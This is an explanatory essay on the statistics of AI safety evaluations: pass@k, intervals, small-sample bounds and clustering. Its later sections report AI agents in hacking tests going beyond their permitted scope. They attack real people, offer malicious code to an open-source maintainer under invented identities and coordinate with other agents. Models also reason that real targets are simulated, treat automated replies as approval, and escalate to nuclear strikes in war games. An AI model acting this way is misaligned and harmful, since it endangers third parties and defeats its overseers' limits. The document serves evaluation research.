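When failures have no consequences, both models eventually succeed, so only the best run matters. When any failure is final, the chance of success equals pass@1. Model A's chance of success falls quickly between these extremes. If each failure has a 10% chance of being final, model A succeeds only 29% of the time, while the more reliable model still succeeds 91% of the time. The calculation assumes unlimited, independent attempts and a constant risk. Real defenders may become more alert after each attempt, which would make reliability even more important.

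OpenAI gives a similar reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench. Some detection systems look for large numbers of attempts to find or exploit flaws, so a model that needs fewer attempts has a better chance of avoiding them. On OpenAI's cyber range, however, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that these scenarios don't yet represent a hardened target with defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence about an attacker practising on a private copy of a network, but it overstates the danger to a network whose defenders would have responded to the first 15 attempts.

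In biology, how much a user gains from repeated attempts depends on what they already know. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Suppose two of a model's 50 protocols would work. An expert may be able to pick out a few promising ones, but a novice choosing at random has a 4% chance of picking one that works, so the best run overstates the help the novice gets.

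The appropriate summary can also differ between parts of one test. On the RNA task, Anthropic compares the mean of a model's eight attempts with the scores of 57 human participants. Its higher benchmark requires the mean to exceed the best human score. One of Mythos 5.1's attempts beat the best human at prediction, but the company didn't count this as meeting the benchmark. That seems right for prediction, because someone with eight sets of predictions and no further measurements can't tell which is the most accurate. The maximum is easier to justify for design, because a laboratory could make and test the sequences from all eight attempts. The design score partly allows for this by counting only the best sequence in each attempt before averaging over attempts.

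Automating a job generally requires reliability too. A junior researcher who did excellent work only one day in 50 wouldn't keep the job. The kernel task is an exception because speed is easy to measure. In comments published by Anthropic, METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, tentatively says that much AI research gives sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually do. If so, the best run will overstate how much of that research a model could take over.

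Averages also distinguish models better than best runs do once success becomes common. Anthropic reports that in a test of exploits for the Firefox browser, with five trials in each of 50 crash categories, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. If all the categories were equally hard for Opus 5, it would succeed at least once in five trials in about 98% of them. The two models would then look almost the same when compared by their best runs, although an attacker with only one attempt would be nearly twice as likely to succeed with Mythos 5.1.

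### What the median can and can't show

The median is the summary least affected by mistakes. Suppose 49 runs on the kernel task achieve a 50-fold speedup and a timing error makes the last one appear to achieve 10,000-fold. The mean rises to 249-fold, above the 100-fold threshold, while the median stays at 50-fold. Errors would have to affect about half the runs to move the median that far. The median is therefore useful for scores with no upper limit, particularly when nobody has had time to read all the transcripts.

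For the same reason, the median can be low even when many runs are severe. Model A could have 24 severe runs out of 50 and still have a median of 17. A rule that used only the median would wrongly classify such a model as clearly below the threshold.

A similar problem appears in other summaries of ordinary performance. In another of Anthropic's hacking tests, a model looks for flaws in about 830 targets from open-source software and receives a score from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that it gained control over what the program does next. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in almost the same share of trials (79.4%, 80.0% and 78.7%), but they reached the top score 4, 13 and 17 times. Because the share of trials above zero counts any kind of flaw, it barely reflected progress on the most dangerous outcome. These results come from different targets, not from repeated runs on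 one task.

A median above the threshold shows that at least half the runs reached it, as on the robot task, and only widespread errors could account for that. A maximum below the threshold is similar evidence for ruling a capability out, if the evaluator did enough runs with good elicitation. In the virus-protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the threshold was a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, each of which would be enough to make the procedure fail. The mean was 4.3, and Anthropic reports that even the best protocol had two, so either summary would have led to the same conclusion.

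Model A falls between these two clear cases, as Opus 4.5 did on the scaffold task. It passes in its best runs but not in its typical ones, so the developer has to ask how someone would use the model.

### How stable is the maximum?

The most serious objection to using the best run is that its score depends on how many runs the developer does. If model A has a true severe rate of 4%, ten runs have a 34% chance of producing at least one score of 92. For the same model, the chance is 87% with 50 runs and 98% with 100. A rule based on the maximum therefore rewards a developer for testing less, and two companies' maximums aren't comparable unless they used the same number of runs.

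The maximum can also jump from one model to the next. With the standard scaffold, Anthropic reports best kernel speedups of 252-fold for Claude Opus 4.5, 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 399-fold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic equates 200-fold with eight hours of human work, so by this measure Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour mark but Opus 4.6 fell short. Opus 4.6 probably hadn't lost the ability, since it reached 427-fold with the experimental scaffold. But we can't tell from a single best score for each model how much of the difference was luck.

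OpenAI's cyber range has similar reversals. GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token, but GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking both failed it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.4 Thinking failed. That one scenario accounts for the whole drop in overall pass rate from 80% to 73%, which OpenAI describes as a step down.

Chance could easily produce such reversals. If a test requires at least one success in 16 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate passes 81% of the time, and one with a 2% rate passes 28% of the time. A model with a 4% rate passes 48% of the time, so two such models would get different results about half the time. If four of the 15 scenarios were this close, chance alone would typically change a model's total by about one scenario. The models may also have differed in ways that mattered for these attacks, but a pass doesn't show whether the model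 succeeded once or 16 times.

This is a good argument against the raw maximum, but a weaker one against pass@k. Pass@k also rises with the number of attempts, k, but k is stated, and the evaluator can set it to match the number of attempts an attacker could make. With k fixed, doing more runs makes the estimate more precise without tending to push it up. The extra runs are essential because when the number of runs equals k, as in the "one in 16" test, the estimator can only give 0% or 100%. A developer who wanted to know the chance of success within 16 attempts would learn much more from 50 or 100 runs than from 16.

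When runs are scored on a scale, the chance that a group of ten runs contains a score at or above the threshold is more useful than the average of the best scores from all possible groups of ten. A developer might choose that average because it varies less than a single maximum, but it is another average that hides the severe results. For model A it is 44, well below the threshold of 80, because 64% of the groups contain no severe run and have a best score of 17. The other 36% contain a score of at least 80.

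### Setting the summary in advance

For model A, then, the main choice is k. Its estimated chance of at least one severe result is 4% for one attempt, 36% for ten and 76% for 25. A developer worried about intrusions into closely watched networks would give most weight to the one-attempt figure. One worried about attackers who can practise privately would use the figures for ten or 25 attempts, or an even larger k based on what those attackers could spend. If both threats are realistic, the model needs to pass both tests, because attackers can still practise privately even if the model has a low success rate against watched networks.

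The developer should choose the summary before seeing the scores, for the same reason that it should write down its exclusion rules in advance. It also has to decide what chance of success is too high, because choosing pass@10 doesn't determine whether 36% crosses the threshold. An alert threshold can reasonably use a large k and a low limit, because a false alarm only leads to more testing.

Publishing the number of successes and runs lets readers check the choice of summary. From 2 successes in 50 runs, anyone can calculate pass@1 or pass@10, which is impossible from a maximum or a pass mark. Readers also need to know which summary each score is. In a test of GPT-5.4 Thinking's ability to sabotage tasks, Apollo Research, a research group, found a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-ten score of 0.74. OpenAI compares these with 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex without saying whether the 0.88 is a mean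 or a best-of-ten score. The older model was ahead by 0.32 if it is a mean, but by only 0.14 if it is a best-of-ten score.

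## How many runs are needed, and what does a clean record show?

The estimated severe rate is 4% for model A, which had two severe runs in 50, and zero for model B, which had none. Both estimates come from small samples, so the true rates could be quite different. A developer needs to know how far off the estimates could be before comparing pass@1 or pass@10 with a limit.

### Zero severe runs

If a model's true severe rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is therefore evidence against high rates, because a high rate would seldom produce one. The usual convention is to reject every rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

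p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs, all harmless | Highest severe rate left open | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Model B's clean record is compatible with a severe rate of up to 5.8%, higher than the 4% estimated for model A. A model that fails all 16 attempts at a scenario on OpenAI's cyber range could still have a success rate of up to 17%.

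The formula uses only the count, so the bound doesn't reflect how close the runs came to the threshold. A model that scored 79 in all 50 runs, just below it, would get the same bound as model B. Developers have good reason to treat these two models differently, but they have to justify doing so with the scores and transcripts.

### Intervals for a small count

When some runs are severe, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The 95% interval contains every true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, would each occur at least 2.5% of the time. For model A, which had two severe runs, it extends from 0.5% to 13.7%. At a true rate of 0.5%, two or more severe runs would occur about 2.5% of the time, as would two or fewer at a true rate of 13.7%.

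Any summary that depends on the rate is also uncertain. Model A's estimated pass@10 was 36%, but a severe rate of 0.5% corresponds to a pass@10 of about 5%, and a rate of 13.7% to about 77%. A developer that had set its limit at 50% could not tell whether model A was above or below it.

Fifty runs are also too few to show that model A is more dangerous than model B. If the two models had the same severe rate and produced two severe runs between them, both runs would come from the same model about half the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if one model had about six severe runs and the other had none, which at a rate of 4% would take roughly 150 runs of each model. More runs narrow the interval slowly. Eight severe runs in 200 is also 4%, with an interval of 1.7% to 7.7%.

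Many published error bars come from the simpler method of taking the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small samples. The standard error is calculated from the observed proportion of successes, so when no run succeeds, the error bar has zero width even though the true success rate may be higher.

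The table applies four methods to the running example. Its upper limits for zero severe runs are higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

| Method | 0 severe runs in 50 | 2 severe runs in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Wilson score | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
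| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also did poorly. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian intervals, since Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. In a test for catastrophic abilities, the extra width is fairly harmless because it makes the upper bound more cautious.

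A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the rate. But the prior can strongly affect the result. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 50 harmless runs leave a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 5.7%. With a prior centred on 1%, equivalent to adding 98 harmless runs to the uniform prior, the same record lowers that limit to 2.0%. Bowyer and colleagues use broad priors for this reason. A developer that wants to use a more favourable prior should have to show the evidence behind it.

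### Ten attempts at "The Last Ones"

AISI's results on a simulated attack show how much these intervals matter. In "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

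| Model | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap between 26% and 65%. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. In 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed the range six times and the older one three times. If they were equally able, chance would split the nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. A Bayesian comparison with uniform priors gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate, which sounds more favourable but reflects the same modest evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have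 needed 40 to 50 attempts for each checkpoint.

Other results also suggest that the newer checkpoint improved. It completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint never completed it.

The word "first" also calls for caution. Opus 4.6 failed to complete "The Last Ones" in ten attempts, but that is consistent with a success rate as high as that of the first Mythos checkpoint. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. AISI reports an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Several older models had only five attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

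The intervals describe one network under one set of conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, treats the network as a single task with nine milestones. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of how often a model can take over this network, which has no active defenders, but would reveal little about other networks. Performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so a bound on the success rate at that limit may not hold for an attacker who uses more tokens.

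### Wilks's formula

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they simulate reactor accidents. Each simulation takes uncertain inputs and produces a result, such as a peak temperature, that has to stay below a safety limit. Many engineers use a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the simulation 59 times and take the largest result as an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence.

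The reasoning takes one step. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of cases, at least one run lands above the percentile, and so does the largest. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, give the general formula, in which N runs bound the share γ of results with confidence β:

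β = 1 − γ^N

This is the formula for a clean record in another form. If all 59 runs of a model score below 80, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of runs would reach 80. Fifty runs, the number for both model A and model B, give only 92% confidence. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 299 runs.

Wilks's formula works for any shape of distribution, so it suits evaluations with many failures and a few successes. It requires the runs to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the results that matter. But it places no limit on how bad the worst 5% of results can be. If model B's highest score in 59 runs was 20, the worst 5% could score 21 or 100, and the formula would still hold. Estimating how bad the unseen results might be requires extrapolation, for instance with extreme value theory, which needs further assumptions.

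The bound also tends to be high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the bound can substantially overpredict the 95th percentile. This is expected, because the largest of 59 results typically lies near the 99th percentile. An analyst can use the second-largest result instead. This requires 93 runs for the same confidence, but it prevents one faulty score from setting the bound.

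A test can also allow for a few failures. Pál and Makai calculate that 92 runs with one failure, or 123 with two, support the claim that the failure rate is below 5% roughly as well as 57 with none. Model A's developer would therefore need another 73 runs without a severe result. If the true rate is 4%, the claim is true, but the chance of 73 such runs in a row is about 5%.

### Why runs on the same task count for less

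So far, each run has counted as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for a question about one task, but developers usually want to know about a whole class of tasks, such as attacks on company networks. They learn much less about such a class from 50 runs on one network than from one run on each of 50 networks.

The phrase "sample size" can be ambiguous. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, on a test with three topics, 150 questions, ten samples per question and one trained model. He says OpenAI measures error bars internally, but anyone publishing them has to make clear how they treat errors that cluster. The 1,500 answers are a large sample of the model's behavior on those questions, but they cover only three topics.

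The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this clustering. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

At an ICC of 0, every task is equally hard for the model and its results vary only by chance. At 1, each task either always succeeds or always fails, so repeating it adds nothing. With T runs on each task, dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

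design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × ICC

If a developer runs 10 tasks five times each and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 runs provide about as much information as 17 independent runs. If all 50 were harmless, the 95% upper bound on the average severe rate across such tasks would be roughly 16%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent runs. This adjustment is rough because a clean record contains no variation from which to estimate the ICC, so the developer has to use a value from similar tests.

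The loss is more severe when all the runs are on a single task. At an ICC of 0.5, model A's 50 runs provide about as much evidence about hacking tasks in general as two runs on different tasks would, and further runs on the same task could never raise that equivalent above two.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (December 2025) measured the ICC by running agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search succeeded in 6.6% of 1,664 runs, 64 on each of 26 questions. Treating those runs as independent would give an interval of about 5.4% to 7.8%, but the study's interval, which allows for the clustering, is 1.0% to 12.2%. By the design effect, the 1,664 runs are equivalent to about 83 independent runs.

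With a fixed budget, adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats. In the study's example, where variation between tasks is five times the variation within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. But four runs per task would probably miss an attack that succeeds 4% of the time. A developer worried about a particular attack still needs to run it many times, and a small budget can't adequately cover both many tasks and many repeats.

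### Stopping when the result pleases

All of these calculations assume that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose instead that the developer plans to release a model after 59 harmless runs in a row, and starts a new batch whenever a severe run appears. A model with a true severe rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing a single batch, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. If the developer reports only the last batch, readers can't distinguish it from a single batch planned in advance.

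Pál and Makai use simulated data to show a related problem. They drew 58 values, the largest of which was about 45, and then repeated the draw 1,000 times from the same distribution. The largest value exceeded 45 in 224 of the repeats and ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. With an acceptance limit of 50, the original sample would have passed and some of the repeats would have failed, although the system had not changed. If an analyst repeats such a test once, the second maximum has an even chance of being higher than the first.

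Stopping at the first severe run can also exaggerate the risk. If an evaluator then estimates the rate of severe runs as one divided by the number of runs, a true rate of 4% gives an average estimate of 13%.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs and report all of them. A developer that wants the option of a second batch can plan for it by requiring 72 harmless runs in each batch instead of 59, which keeps the total chance of wrongly passing a model with a 5% severe rate below 5% over two batches. A Bayesian analysis doesn't need this correction, because its result depends on the prior and the data and not on why testing stopped. However, it still has to include all the data, including any failed batches.

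### Can testing establish very low rates?

Safety engineers had a version of this argument in the 1990s, over software that controls aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could contribute to such a claim. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they calculated the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ as:

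t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free is therefore even. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. By the same reasoning, model B has only about an even chance of another 50 harmless runs after its first 50.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year by a more conventional method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

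Besides test results, engineers have evidence from how a system was built and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but find that it adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless models in a row, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being harmless. This assumes the ninth is similar to the others, which is doubtful when each model is meant to be more capable than the last.

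Faster testing is a stronger reply. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They point out that other doubts then arise, such as whether the test setup and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

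A developer can put a short question to a model millions of times, but 3,000 attempts at "The Last Ones" with AISI's full budget could use 300 billion tokens. Even if they all failed, they would not rule out a success rate of 0.1%. Once a test is large enough to detect one severe run in a million, the number of runs could matter less than an automated judge that misses one severe run in ten, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

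Some engineers instead wanted to drop numerical claims about software altogether. Others defended certification by approved working practices on the grounds that the one-in-a-billion figure could not be proved. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They think a calculation that shows limited grounds for confidence before deployment is useful to whoever has to decide. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do.

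A practical number of runs may be enough to test for a capability threshold. An attack that works once in 100,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can make only 100, so a few thousand runs could support the conclusion that the model is below the threshold for that attacker, if the elicitation was good. The limited number of runs is a much more serious problem for harmful actions that a model takes unprompted, because a rate far too low to appear in any practical test can still produce many incidents among millions of users.

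Changing the model weakens the evidence further. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long failure-free period afterwards to trust the software as much as they did before. The same applies when a developer retrains model A to remove its severe behaviour. The earlier harmless runs came from a different checkpoint, and the two versions of Mythos Preview show that results from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

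## What do a few runs with harmful actions show about a model?

Model A scored 92 on a task that told it to attack. Suppose the task had instead been to test one machine, and in two of the 50 runs the model had also attacked a machine outside the test. The estimated rate and its interval wouldn't change, but the two runs would be evidence of a propensity, because nobody had asked the model to attack the other machine.

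When evaluators test for a capability, the best run matters because an attacker can try again and recreate whatever conditions helped. Frequency matters much more for harmful actions a model takes unprompted, because nobody is trying to cause them. That frequency depends on the test conditions. Switching off a model's filters and giving it open internet access helps evaluators measure what it can do, but makes the results a less accurate guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

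### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in its own hacking tests. In July 2026, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on the two ranges. In each run, an agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run.

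They then reviewed the full set and found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. The agents took these actions on the live internet, against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach its users. The agent offered malicious code to a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

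Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The remaining five models took none.

### Counting actions and counting runs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's 17 harmful actions fell in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Dividing actions by runs would give 40%, which overstates the share of runs affected because one run can contain several actions. The table gives the rate per run for each model, with exact intervals of the kind used earlier for model A.

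| Model | Actions | Runs with such actions | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 17 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The other five models had no harmful runs, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine harmless runs give an interval of 0% to 34% for the rate of harmful runs, which includes the rate observed for Mythos 5.

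The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain by chance. If both had the same underlying rate, ten such runs would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. However, this calculation and all the intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't.

### Agents that found each other's work

AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them.

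The figure of 9 in 43 combines how often Mythos 5 leaves the scope of a test on its own and how often it does so after finding such an offer from another agent. If all nine agents acted independently, the first rate is about 21%. If one agent started and the other eight followed, it could be as low as 1 in 43, or 2%, with an interval of 0.1% to 12%. The true rate is probably in between, and counting more of the 19 actions wouldn't help estimate it.

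The clustering weakens the statistical evidence, but it also matters for risk, because agents in ordinary use share the internet too. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a separate case in which OpenAI's models used a software repository as a message board. If one agent's misconduct makes another's more likely, incidents will come in bursts, and a rate measured on isolated runs will understate how severe a burst can be.

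### How much did the test conditions contribute?

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution and lists several of its own choices that contributed to it. It had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. Its instructions did not specifically forbid agents to use the open internet against others or to deceive people, because AISI had not thought such warnings necessary for models with alignment training. But according to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

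The task was also hard, and sometimes harder than AISI intended. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But this doesn't fully explain the incident, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

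The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" and pointed out in *Incident Report* (2026) that AISI had given the agents unrestricted internet access and switched off the filters. This is a strong criticism of how AISI contained the test, but it explains the models' behavior less convincingly, because internet access was a standard part of the evaluation and agents still stayed within scope in 112 of the 122 runs. Access made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 made most of them.

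Mythos 5 may have mistaken its targets for part of the exercise. It called the people it was attacking "personas". If it really believed they were simulated, the nine runs would be evidence of poor judgement about its surroundings and weaker evidence about its willingness to harm people.

### Replaying the decision to attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the history of their work with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The researchers made such a summary of the run as it stood just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied all the responses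 from the outside world. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four edits that added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of 3% to 31%).

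So an honest mistake can't be the whole explanation. The pattern of the model's errors is further evidence of this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid justifications that appeared in models' answers about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Random confusion should produce some mistakes in each direction. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning", although their replays can't show how training produced it.

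The replays make a poor estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, however, because they start at the point where the model is about to attack. Anthropic ran replays of its own. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those that started from one particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The rate for a whole run depends on how often the model gets to such a point:

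chance of attack in a run = chance of reaching the decision × chance of attacking from there

If one in ten full runs reached this decision, and an attack could not happen any other way, an attack rate of 83% in replays would mean a rate of about 8% in full runs.

The starting point can also change how models compare. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.5, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in a separate AISI test that did not begin with another model's half-finished plan. A model that rarely starts an attack may still finish one, which matters for any agent that takes over work from others.

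### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI published that test on 28 September 2026. It measured how often OpenAI's models would carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack during a security exercise. The whole test ran in simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

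Percentages alone don't show how precise these results are. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that gives both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The intervals would then be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. With more runs, they would be narrower.

The instructions clearly affected Astra's behaviour. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The test sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is better than attacking without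 asking, and part of Astra's high rate may reflect how the test answered its questions.

OpenAI's testing appears to contradict AISI's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where an automated check flagged serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts.

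| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks in a simulated security exercise | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI: higher-severity flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 (0.06%) | 73 (0.13%) |

Astra looks almost five times worse than Sol in the first row and about twice as good in the second. The second result is unlikely to be due to chance, since 107 flags would seldom split 34 to 73 if each were equally likely to fall on either model. The tests measured different things. Attacking is part of the job in a security exercise, while a model has little reason to attack anyone during an ordinary coding task. OpenAI's flags also covered other behaviour, such as using a credential to read private messages or bypassing a safeguard in a deployment script. Both results can be right, but we can infer little from either about how the models behave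 in the other setting.

Simulation awareness adds a further doubt, and AISI names it as the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality because it believes its targets are fictional, or it may hold back because it suspects a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think such a suspicion may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replays. They left Astra out of that experiment because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the result.

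They still recommend treating harmful actions in simulations as important evidence, even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This has been hard to dispute since July, when Mythos 5 called its targets simulated although they were real people. A model's belief that its targets are simulated therefore can't reliably excuse harmful actions in a test.

### Nuclear strikes in war games

The same dispute arose earlier over simulated wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight invented nations. Each turn, the models chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated conflicts to some degree, and a few runs ended in a nuclear strike. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose the most violent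 actions most often.

In more recent games, nuclear use has been the normal result. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in a crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, though all-out strategic attacks remained rare.

The difference between "rare" and "almost always" doesn't establish a trend, because both the models and the game changed. Payne started with a nuclear standoff, while the 2024 study began with milder scenarios, including one with no conflict. Separating the effects of the model and the game would require running the old game with the new models. Both studies show that language models will choose nuclear use in a game, but neither measures how often a model would recommend it to a real government, where the options, the information and the people in charge would all be different.

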